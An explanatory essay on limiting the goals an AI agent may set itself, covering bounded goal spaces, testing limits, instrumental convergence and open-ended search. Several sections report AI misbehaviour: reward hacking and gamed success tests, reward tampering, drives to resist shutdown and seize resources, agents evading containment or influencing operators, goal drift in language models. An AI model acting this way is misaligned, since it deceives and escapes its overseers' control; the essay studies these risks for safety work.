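# Restricting the goals an AI agent can set itself: safety benefits, limits and costs

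## Goals, goal spaces and agents that set their own goals

An AI agent is a computer system that observes an environment and acts in it to bring about some goal. Usually a person assigns the goal, as when a user asks for a flight booking or a programmer writes the score that a game-playing program learns to raise. Some agents also have self-set goals, which they choose or make themselves. Researchers call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". The idea comes from developmental robotics, a field that models machines on the way children learn, and it later merged with reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward. Children stack cups without anyone asking them to, and they learn skills by doing it. An agent that sets its own goals might likewise learn many skills without an engineer specifying every task.

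Designers of an agent that sets its own goals can give it a bounded goal space, in which they fix the available goals, or the rules for building goals, before the agent starts. Or they can allow open goal invention, in which the agent forms goals outside any list or rule they set. The bounded option looks safer because people can examine a list of goals in advance, which they can't do with goals that don't exist yet. How much safer it actually is depends a good deal on what a goal is inside the agent.

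### The parts of a goal-setting agent

An agent's goal space is the set of all the goals it can represent and therefore choose. For example, a robot might tidy a room with six objects (a cup, a book, a sock, a toy, a lamp and a vase) and five places to put them (shelf, basket, table, drawer and floor). If each goal puts one object in one place, such as "cup on shelf", the robot's goal space has 6 × 5 = 30 goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), defines each goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For the robot, z could be one number for the object and one for the place.

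A selection rule picks one goal out of the thirty. Drawing at random would waste hours on placements that the robot has already mastered or that its arm cannot manage, so a common remedy is to favour goals on which the agent's performance is changing. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains an estimator of the agent's chance of success at each goal and compares its current estimate with an earlier one. The absolute difference is the learning progress, and the agent draws goals in proportion to it. Suppose the robot's success rate at "cup on shelf" has risen from 0.40 to 0.65, and its rate at "sock in basket" from 0.98 to 0.99. The scores are 0.25 and 0.01, so the robot practises with the cup 25 times as often, apart from a share of purely random draws that ensures neglected goals are still tried. A fall in success counts as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to skills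 it is losing. The calculation does not consider whether anyone wants the cup on the shelf.

The policy maps the current state of the room and the chosen goal to the next movement, repeating this until the attempt ends. The achievement test, the function R, then returns a result. For placements the test can be geometric, for example returning 1 if the cup stands within five centimetres of a mark on the shelf and 0 otherwise. A goal in words, such as "put the toys away", has no distance to measure, so designers write a program that checks the conditions or train a classifier to judge whether the scene fits the sentence. The result is used to update the policy and usually the selection rule, and the robot draws another goal.

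The achievement test is easy to overlook, but it largely determines what a goal means. A designer who approves thirty labels has approved thirty outcomes only if the tests match the labels. If the classifier for "toys away" also accepts toys under the rug, the robot will learn to put them there, and the designer won't be able to tell from the label.

Setting a goal is also different from inventing one. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the codes, the range of valid goals and all the tests. The tidying robot qualifies because it chooses which goals to pursue, although they all come from its designers' list. Most of the systems in the survey had similarly bounded goal spaces. Colas and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming because they want an agent that learns to represent and generate goals as well as choose among them.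 One algorithm they describe, IMAGINE, goes further by recombining sentences it encountered in training. A robot built that way, having encountered "wash the sock" and "put the cup in the basket", could set itself the goal of washing the cup. This is a borderline case of inventing a goal, because the designers chose the method of recombination but the pieces came from the agent's experience.

### How quickly a goal space outgrows inspection

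If each goal places one of six objects in one of five locations, there are 30 possible goals, few enough to list on a sheet of paper. Allowing goals that combine placements of up to three different objects raises the total to 2,905. There are 15 ways to choose two objects and 25 ways to place them, which adds 375 goals, and 20 ways to choose three objects and 125 ways to place them, which adds 2,500. At a minute per attempt, trying each goal once takes about 48 hours, which is tedious but feasible. If a goal may place anything from one to all six objects, there are 46,655 goals, and trying each once takes a little over a month of continuous trials.

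If a goal can be any string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ goals would remain. This is still a bounded goal space, because the set is finite and its designers fixed the rule in advance, but nobody can check every goal in it.

Even a finite goal space can be too large to check goal by goal. Gaven and colleagues worked with Little-Zoo, a text-only environment in which an agent grasps objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and the designers' rules yield about 20 million combinations, 80% of them impossible. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion in a scene with no water, because the food chain starts with plants. Even with a subset of 25,000 goals, Gaven and colleagues judged that repeatedly measuring the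 agent's ability on each one would take too many episodes. A single attempt at every goal would have taken 25,000 episodes, half the length of the training run they were studying, and the measurements become outdated as the agent learns. They were measuring competence, and a person could read 25,000 instructions to look for objectionable goals, but reading a goal does not show what the agent will do to reach it.

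People can sometimes reason about a large goal space from the rule that builds it, without checking each goal. The rule for the 46,655 placement goals, for example, shows that they all concern the same six objects and five places. The rule "twenty words from the dictionary" supports no comparable claim about its goals. The size of a goal space therefore matters less than whether its rule lets someone say something useful about every goal in it.

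### Four different things to restrict

"The agent's goals are restricted" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The strictest reading is a limit on which goals the agent can represent. The robot with a two-number code cannot adopt the goal "cat in the drawer", even if asked, because the code has no number for the cat.

A limit on which goals the agent may adopt is weaker. A robot with a language model can process "burn the letters", so a filter, a written rule or a trained disposition has to keep it from acting on the sentence. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's commentary on its rules for model behaviour, contains a written limit of this kind. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously as a goal of their own, although they can represent that goal, and wants them to follow a ranked chain of instructions instead.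 For robots, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose a less direct arrangement in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*. A person has a purpose, such as having fruit sorted into containers. The robot holds an internal counterpart of that purpose, which designers hardwire or the robot learns, and it looks for concrete goals that serve it in whichever kitchen it is in. The robot may still discover goals nobody listed, but the purpose steers which ones it seeks. The researchers acknowledge that getting the internal counterpart to match what the person wanted is an open problem.

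Affordances are the actions, tools and permissions available to an agent. Locking the drawer makes the goal "sock in drawer" unreachable but leaves it in the goal space. Restricting goals without restricting affordances is more worrying, because a robot with thirty harmless goals and a powerful arm can smash the vase on its way to the shelf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that an agent's power to affect the world can vary greatly with its tools and surroundings even when the model stays the same.

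Agents can also differ in how hard they pursue a goal. The robot could stop when the cup is on the shelf, or it could go on to check the shelf every minute, wedge the cup in place and block the door in case somebody moves it, since each of these makes the cup more likely to stay there. Capping the agent's time or energy, or the certainty it requires, curbs such behaviour without removing any goals from the list.

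Instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues only because they help it reach another goal, make it harder to say what a restriction covers. To put the book on a full shelf, the robot must first make room, which is not one of the thirty goals. If the robot's planner has to build every subgoal out of the thirty placements ("lamp on table", then "book on shelf"), the restriction covers subgoals too. If the planner may compose subgoals freely, the agent picks its main goals from a small space and its subgoals from a much larger one. Both designs exist. In the layered systems that Colas and colleagues survey, a high-level policy issues subgoals to a low-level one. Engineers usually define the space of subgoals by hand, for instance as positions in a maze, but some newer systems learn it.

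### Complex goals and autonomous agents

An agent with a restricted goal space need not be one that people supervise closely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy and goal complexity on separate scales. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full). Goal complexity runs from GC.0, where the agent has no goal, to GC.5, where it generates its own goal structures "in an unbounded way" and interprets underspecified objectives.

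Existing systems score quite differently on the two scales. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets A.3 for autonomy because it plays without supervision, but only GC.2 for goal complexity because its only aim is to win and it cannot generate goals outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 has more complex goals (GC.3) but less autonomy (A.2), since it waits for a person to start each task. A Waymo driverless car rates high on both, at A.4 and GC.4. It balances safety, speed and comfort in city traffic with little human help, though a passenger orders the trip.

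Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place self-generated goals at the top of the complexity scale, which awkwardly ties a goal's origin to its complexity. But the tidying robot sets its own very simple goals, and the Waymo car has a complex goal that was assigned to it. It seems better to treat origin separately when judging a restriction on self-set goals. Complexity still matters because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue, people can check an agent with simple goals by comparing its output with its instructions, but may find long plans and trade-offs between values too difficult to evaluate directly.

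### When goals are sentences

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can identify the goal space, which is difficult for agents built on large language models. Their goals are sentences, and a model that can process any sentence can represent any goal a sentence can express. Developers therefore mostly can't limit which goals the agent can represent, so they try to limit which goals it adopts. They typically do this through a system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent that writes its own tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, they note that the agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains those tasks, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". That is true, but such a loose constraint rules out very little.

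The line between assigned and self-set goals is also blurry. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user assigned the goal, but the assistant in effect decided what would count as achieving it, and so supplied most of the goal's content. An agent that turns a vague request into a list of ten tasks has written those tasks itself, and whether to call them instrumental subgoals or self-set goals is partly a matter of taste.

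*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to stray progressively from the objective it started with. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly models keep to the goal in their system prompt, which was to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio. As they managed the portfolio, the models received a stream of messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. Drift ranged from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it was in the others. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero.

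The result did not hold when the setting changed. Several newer models, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued to drift when they took over a portfolio and message history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. In another test, Menon and colleagues removed the pressure and only added a user message that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so very poorly. GPT-5.1 was the only model that performed consistently well across the tests.

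These experiments were small, with ten runs per condition in the trading simulation, and used models that are no longer the newest. Better training may well close the gap. The experiments also used assigned goals, so they do not show what a model would choose for itself. But they matter for any plan to limit an agent's goals by prompt, because the strength of the limit varied with the model and the rest of its context. The limit set by the tidying robot's two-number code does not vary in this way.

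### Control, foresight and competitiveness

The case for restricting self-set goals turns on three questions, and a person could reasonably answer yes to one and no to another.

A bounded goal space helps people control an agent if it gives them a property they can check before the agent runs and rely on afterwards. The example of the thirty-goal robot suggests that it can do this for the goals themselves. However, the robot's achievement tests, its subgoals and the vase in its way are reasons to doubt that checking an agent's goals is enough to check its behaviour.

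Open goal invention may lead to ends that designers did not foresee, or cannot judge when they see them. Baldassarre and colleagues worry that a curious robot might search a personal bag or enter a forbidden room because there is something to learn there. The concern is greater for open-ended systems, which keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from, because their builders partly want to be surprised. Surprising goals are not necessarily harmful, though, and how often they are is an empirical question.

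Colas and colleagues argue that a bounded goal space does not let an agent keep acquiring new skills without end, as children seem to. If they are right and that kind of learning matters for useful work, developers who restrict goals will fall behind those who do not, and the restriction may not last even if it works. If capable agents can manage with assigned goals and a well-chosen bounded space, the restriction will do little harm to competitiveness, and there is little reason to go without it.

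## Arguments about what restricting goals can guarantee

The case for a bounded goal space has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent cannot aim at an outcome that it has no way to represent.
2. People can read through a fixed set of goals and strike out any they object to.
3. People can test what the agent does under each goal that remains.
4. Therefore people can know in advance that the agent will behave acceptably.

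The opening premise, the argument from representability, is the most attractive part. If an agent has no representation of something bad, it seems unable to do it, whereas testing can show only that nobody has seen the agent do it yet.

### What an agent cannot represent

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, applies the argument to a chess program. Programmers define the program's search space, the set of possibilities it looks through for a good move, which for chess contains only positions and moves. Winning has no meaning outside that set. More computing power lets the program search further ahead, but it will never find the option of stealing a faster computer, because that option isn't in the search space.

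The post concedes that a wider search space changes the answer. In its example, someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. It would not be surprising if the drone killed its opponent.

The chess program uses the same vocabulary for goals and means, so a limit on one also limits the other. The tidying robot has only thirty goals, but its arm can make any sequence of movements that its joints allow. It cannot adopt "cat in drawer" as a goal, but the cat could still end up there. Knowing which goals an agent can represent supports conclusions about which goals it will choose, but wider conclusions about its behaviour need other evidence, such as testing.

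### How much testing can add

Suppose that engineers give the robot the goal "cup on shelf" 300 times and it succeeds every time without an accident. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. So the tests don't rule out a robot that fails almost once in every 100 attempts, which would mean about one accident a day at 100 placements a day.

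Confidence about the whole goal space takes more, because thirty goals give a bad result thirty chances to slip through by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the engineers can divide the permitted 5% by 30. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05/30 raises the bound to about 2.1%, and getting it back down to 1% would take nearly 640 trials per goal. The same calculation for the larger placement spaces, at one trial a minute, gives these figures:

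| Goals | Trials, at 300 per goal | Time needed | 95% upper bound for all goals at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5 hours | 1.0% |
| 30 | 9,000 | 6 days | 2.1% |
| 2,905 | 871,500 | 20 months | 3.6% |
| 46,655 | 13,996,500 | 27 years | 4.5% |

Engineers could save time by testing the agent on goals drawn at random. If they make 300 attempts, each at a freshly drawn goal, and see no failure, the average failure rate over the goal space is below about 1%, however large the space is. But with 2,905 goals, the agent could fail every time on 28 of them and the average would still be below 1%.

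All these figures assume that people use the same robot the engineers tested, in the same sort of room. The test results go out of date as the robot learns, and freezing its policy after testing would stop it from acquiring new skills.

A 1% failure rate is also a poor standard where failures are serious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with aviation, which keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. To support a rate of one in a billion attempts by trials alone, the engineers would need about three billion runs per goal without a failure, which would take some 5,700 years at one a minute. Evidence for such low rates has to come largely from analysing the design. A bounded goal space may help more with this analysis than with testing, because an engineer can reason about every placement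 of six known objects.

### Harmless goals and harmful means

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that an AI system with harmless goals can still do harm. He also uses a chess player as his example, in this case a robot. In a talk on the subject, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that a robot wins no games once it is switched off, so a powerful robot that aims to win will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more computers, because they would help it find better moves, and its goal gives it no reason to care whose they are.

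Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. None of these aims would appear on the list that people inspected.

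Limiting an agent to modest goals doesn't necessarily limit what it does to achieve them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it is 99% sure, and success has a utility of 1. A round of checks and repairs that raises its confidence to 99.9% adds 0.009 to its expected utility, and another that raises it to 99.99% adds 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if checking doesn't reduce its utility, the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources to check with. If each round reduces its utility by 0.001, it stops after the first. Shortening the list of goals an agent can set doesn't add this kind of penalty.

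An intermediate aim can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He finds that the leading arguments don't show what a prediction of catastrophe would require, which is that agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

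Thorstad's reply is less reassuring about restricted agents, especially capable ones with a single narrow motive, than about agents with broad and humane motives. He stays out of the bank because of the other things he values, but an agent whose whole motivation is one placement out of thirty has no competing values unless its designers build them in elsewhere. He is also arguing about the end of human control, so his reply doesn't cover harms that involve no power-seeking, such as a robot breaking a vase.

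In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a decision tree and represents ignorance of its final goals by drawing its preferences over outcomes at random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he proves that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about what the agent wants, so the claim often yields no prediction. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The need for information about goals gives designers a modest reason to favour a bounded goal space, though Tarsney doesn't make this argument himself. Someone who has the list of goals may be able to work out the means that would serve each one.

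The most direct way to stop an agent from using harmful means is to limit the means available to it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses the dangers of lost control only if it combines affordances (ways to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. Restricting an agent's goals removes none of them, since an agent with thirty possible goals can be just as goal-directed as one with millions. Bengio and colleagues would rather build systems with no goals of their own, but they accept that narrow agents, such as a driving system or a robot that runs drug experiments, might operate safely if designers confine both their knowledge and their actions to one domain.

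How well such limits hold depends on what the agent understands. Omohundro predicted that an intelligent system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it could not do itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can influence the people who operate it. A locked drawer will stop a robot that models only objects and places, but is much weaker protection against an agent that knows about locks, keys and the people who carry them.

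Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among good-enough actions instead of taking the best one it can find. Suppose designers have a source of plans they mostly trust, and one plan in 1,000 from it is harmful. If the agent draws at random from the best-scoring tenth of those plans, the chance of drawing a harmful one is at most 1 in 100, even if every harmful plan scores in the top tenth. An agent that always took the top-scoring plan might take a harmful one every time. This limit on the risk depends on where the trusted source of plans comes from, which *Embedded Agency* raises as a problem.

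Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that a general cut in optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would weaken all of the agent's planning and execution. It is more favourable towards short-sighted training, in which outcomes beyond a set time have no influence on how the agent learns. Such training gives the agent no incentive to develop elaborate long-range schemes and need not harm its performance over short periods. That would suit the tidying robot, which finishes each job in a minute, but it would seriously limit an agent that has to run a project for weeks.

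### Goals that describe only the end state

The goal "cup on shelf" describes how the room should look when the robot has finished. If two attempts leave the cup in the same place, but the arm knocks over a vase in one of them, an achievement test that checks only the cup's position will score them equally. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses a similar broken vase to explain negative side effects. The designers' goal is correct but incomplete, because the score includes no penalty for damage. Lehman considers it unrealistic, and at best tedious, to anticipate every mishap and write it into the score by hand.

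A narrow goal space can make this worse. The robot has no code for the carpet, a glass of water or somebody's foot, so it cannot aim to harm them, but its designers also cannot combine its goals into an instruction to leave them alone.

The goal language does include the vase, so designers could ask for "cup on shelf and vase on table". But the robot could satisfy that goal by throwing the vase across the room and then putting it back, and a careless test might still pass if the vase were in pieces. The condition people care about, "without breaking anything on the way", concerns the whole attempt, so designers can't express it in a language that describes only end states.

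Designers can, however, put a rule about conduct outside the goal space. Lehman mentions penalties for changing the environment as one remedy. A simple version would score each attempt as G − λD, where G is 1 if the cup reaches the shelf and 0 otherwise, D measures how much else changed, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. With λ = 0.5 and a broken vase counted as D = 3, a clumsy success scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, worse than the 0 for doing nothing, while a careful success scores 1. The robot still has only thirty goals to choose from, because the penalty is a fixed rule that applies to all of them. The objection therefore defeats a restriction to end states alone, but not a bounded goal space combined with a fixed rule about conduct.

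The hard part is then defining D, because somebody has to decide which changes count, and tidying a room always changes it. Opening the curtains is probably fine, but wiping a whiteboard may not be. Bengio and colleagues argue that a foolproof definition of unacceptable behaviour could require listing an exponentially large number of cases. If forty things in a room can each be either damaged or intact, there are about a trillion combinations. The instruction "damage nothing" covers them all, but only if the robot can recognise damage. Recognising damage to forty different things takes a far broader model of the world than moving six of them. It therefore seems sensible to restrict the goals the robot can choose but let it perceive much more than those goals involve.

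### When the achievement test is wrong

A chess robot probably keeps a count of its wins in memory. Omohundro notes that if designers define its goal as making that count as large as possible, the robot can increase the count without playing chess. Lehman describes an office-cleaning robot whose score rises with each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes to clean up. Thorstad recounts a case in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top. The system learned to stand the red block on end instead.

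The goals were unobjectionable, but the way each system measured success was flawed. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world. That is surely right, but a robot learns about the world through sensors, so in practice it still relies on a measurement.

A bounded goal space makes it easier to check the tests for success. With thirty goals, engineers can check each goal's test against photographs of rooms that people have already judged. An agent that invents a goal also needs a test for it. If the agent builds that test itself, nobody has compared it with what a person would count as success, and perhaps nobody yet knows what success at that goal would look like.

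Still, a test is hard to check. Suppose the classifier for "toys away" wrongly accepts one scene in 1,000. Engineers who try it on 300 random scenes have a 74% chance of seeing no mistake. The robot's attempts are not random, because it repeats whatever has earned a reward, including any action that fooled the classifier.

*Embedded Agency* relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Some of the resulting failures tend to appear only under strong optimisation. Adversarial failures, in which something actively exploits the gap between measure and purpose, are the hardest to observe beforehand. So an achievement test that worked well with a weak robot needs checking again after the robot improves.

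The extreme case is reward tampering, where an agent takes control of the mechanism that supplies its reward. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a bear that performs tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take them from the trainer's hand. They argue that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the best policy for an agent that wants as much long-term reward as possible. Their argument also assumes that training leaves the agent wanting reward itself, which is only one of the things it might learn to want. The argument from representability applies here too, because a robot whose planner contains only objects and places cannot plan to overwrite a memory location, while a general agent that understands computers can.

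### When the agent learns a different goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns an unintended goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour in new situations. It can happen even if the designers correctly specify what they want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it if and only if it got the coin. The coin usually sat at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

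The tidying robot could go wrong in the same way. If the basket stood under the window throughout training, the robot may have learned to respond to the goal "sock in basket" by carrying the sock to the window. It would then pass all 300 trials in the training room, but if someone moved the basket, it would drop the sock on the floor where the basket used to be.

"Sock under window" was never in the goal space, which exposes an ambiguity in the argument from representability. Designers fix the codes that the robot can receive as goals, but training determines what the robot does with a code, and what it has learned to represent internally may not match the label. An agent can't aim at what it has no way to represent, but the designers' list of codes may be a poor guide to what the trained policy represents.

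The obvious remedy is to move the furniture during training and testing. A small goal space reduces the number of trials this requires, but the number can still be large. If ten features of the room can each vary in two ways, there are 1,024 arrangements, and testing thirty goals 300 times in each would take about 9.2 million trials, or more than 17 years at one a minute. Simulation would be quicker, but the simulated rooms would have to resemble real ones. Engineers can also test a random sample of arrangements, which estimates average performance but may miss the arrangement where the basket has moved.

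Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become less of a problem as AI systems become more capable. In one example he discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He says any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. He thinks that no known example comes close to the severity a catastrophe would require, and that many rely on very simple systems.

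Thorstad has a point about the examples, since a game character that collects keys is very different from an AI that takes over the world. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that a model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but an agent can recognise that people would disapprove of its plan and, as Bengio and colleagues warn, carry on because the plan still earns the most reward. The broad training that Thorstad relies on also produces systems that can represent almost any goal, so designers who want to restrict goals could get its benefits only by giving up the strict limit that the robot's thirty codes provide.

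### What evolution suggests about invented goals

A restricted agent can still use harmful means, satisfy faulty tests and learn the wrong lesson from training, but so can an agent that forms its own goals. Designers of the second kind of agent also have to worry about where its goals come from.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) study this problem for open-ended search, which can produce agents that learn. They distinguish three levels of objective. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, which normally includes not hurting anyone. The explicit incentives are what the search selects for. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

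In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly always states the ideal objective directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often closer to a guess at what will lead to that objective. An experimenter who wants intelligence might let digital organisms compete to survive and reproduce, hoping that intelligence will help them do so.

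Ecoffet and colleagues write mainly about searches that produce agents, but the same levels apply to a robot that invents its own goals. Its designers may hope it learns useful household skills and write a rule that favours learning progress. A robot that gets steadily better at taking door locks apart does very well by that rule. A robot with a bounded goal space can follow the same rule and never choose that goal, because locks aren't among its options. Once the robot can invent goals, the gap between what the designers hope for and what the rule favours begins to affect which goals it has.

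Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels with humans. Evolution's explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, but people mostly pursue other things, such as food and sex, that led to survival and reproduction in their ancestors' environment. When the environment changed, pursuing these things no longer reliably had that result. Obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in rich countries than starvation does, and people use birth control to have sex without reproducing.

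Ecoffet and colleagues also see a good side to agents departing from the incentives they are given, though the prospect is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to stick to its designers' purposes. Human reason originally served survival and reproduction, but it later allowed people to question their own desires and build cultures and institutions with other aims. They argue that a society that single-mindedly maximised reproduction would discard creativity, love, justice and much else as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came from humanity's departure from evolution's incentive. Some designers of open-ended systems might therefore want their agents to depart from their incentives too.

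The analogy with a designer holds in one important respect, because someone who runs an open-ended search chooses the conditions and the selection pressure but does not write the agents' motives directly. It is reasonable to expect that such agents will acquire motives that merely accompanied success during the search, and that some of those motives will lead to other outcomes when conditions change.

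The analogy with evolution fails in another respect. Evolution has no ideal objective, and Ecoffet and colleagues analyse it only as if it had aimed at beneficial intelligence. When people invented contraception, there was no designer to be disappointed. The people who judge that humanity's departure from evolution's incentives went well are products of that departure, and they judge it by the values it gave them. The designer of an AI system is in evolution's position. An agent that outgrew its incentives might be equally pleased with its new values, while its designers might be appalled. The human case shows that agents can value what their departure produces, but it gives designers little reason to expect that they will value it too.

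Ecoffet and colleagues mention one way an agent's values might come to match people's. If moral realism is true, meaning that some ethical claims are objectively correct, capable agents may be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people by reasoning. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to count on this. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be highly skilled in this sense and still fail to grasp moral truths, even if those truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them.

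Unlike evolution, designers can also watch what emerges and intervene. The evidence from biology on how well this works is mixed. People turned wolves into friendly and useful dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production gave rise to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without solving the problem.

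Ecoffet and colleagues draw few confident recommendations from this handful of cases, which also differ in a way that seems relevant. The fox breeders wanted tameness and selected for it over many generations, so their explicit incentive nearly matched their ideal objective. The toads were released into an ecosystem where nobody controlled what happened next, and their ordinary behaviour did harm there without any new goals. If the foxes are a good model, close supervision can shape even the products of an open-ended process. But the breeders were selecting for a trait they could recognise when they saw it, and it would be harder to select for the harmlessness of a goal that no one has encountered before.

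Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how predictable an open-ended search is by running it for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the copies all produced similar agents, designers would have some basis for forecasting the results of a search.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected safety work on open-ended search to look much like safety work on powerful agents trained by reinforcement learning. He thought the same problems would need solving in both cases, though their difficulty would differ. That seems right about faulty tests and misgeneralised goals, which affect both. But a difference in difficulty can be large enough to decide which kind of system to build. Ecoffet and colleagues ask, for example, how a search could find desirable results without ever trying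 a catastrophic one. A designer who gives the agent a short list of goals can remove those that people recognise as catastrophic before the agent starts, whereas a designer who lets the agent invent goals has to catch each bad one after the agent thinks of it and before the agent acts on it.

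## Formal results on novelty, goal depth and combined systems

People can catch an agent's bad goals in time only if they have some idea of what goals it will set next and their earlier checks still apply. A few mathematical results bear on these conditions, but each rests on assumptions that real agents only partly meet.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and they offer a definition to make the claim precise. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be research papers, game-playing policies or goals. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, X_T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. With E standing for the average over chance, the system is open-ended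 for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops learning will always meet a later artifact that is even harder to predict, while an observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts any given artifact better. The simplest loss with both properties is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. For example, a student who has read only the first ten of a laboratory's papers has a loss of 10 on the twentieth, which falls to 1 once they have read nineteen.

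Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why both novelty and learnability are necessary. A screen of random static stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels stays novel, but it isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

The number of goals a system has is evidently a poor guide to how long it will keep surprising people. The definition does not specify a number of goals, so a system with only one can satisfy it. The first example Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, which aims only to win at Go. They treat the successive policies from its training as the artifacts. Expert players found these policies surprising and could improve by studying them, but AlphaGo kept finding new ones that still beat these players. AdA, an agent that learns in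 a simulated 3D world, has 25 billion possible tasks, yet its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training because the tasks are not rich enough and its neural network is too small.

Whether the tidying robot satisfies novelty depends on what the observer is watching. If the artifacts are the placements it completes, there are only thirty. Leaving chance aside, one of them is the most surprising to an observer who has stopped learning, and nothing later can exceed it, so novelty fails. If the artifacts are the arm's movements along the way, their variety may be practically endless. Restricting the robot's goals therefore limits how novel its placements can be but does little to limit the novelty of its movements.

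Observers can also disagree about whether the same system is open-ended. An oracle that knew perfect play would never find anything novel in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. An average player would find it novel early in training but would at some point stop learning from it, and it would then no longer be open-ended for that player. So a system whose inventions humans can no longer understand does not count as open-ended for humans, though it is presumably more worrying than one that does. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an open-ended system worth building has to ensure that its human observers can still understand and learn from it.

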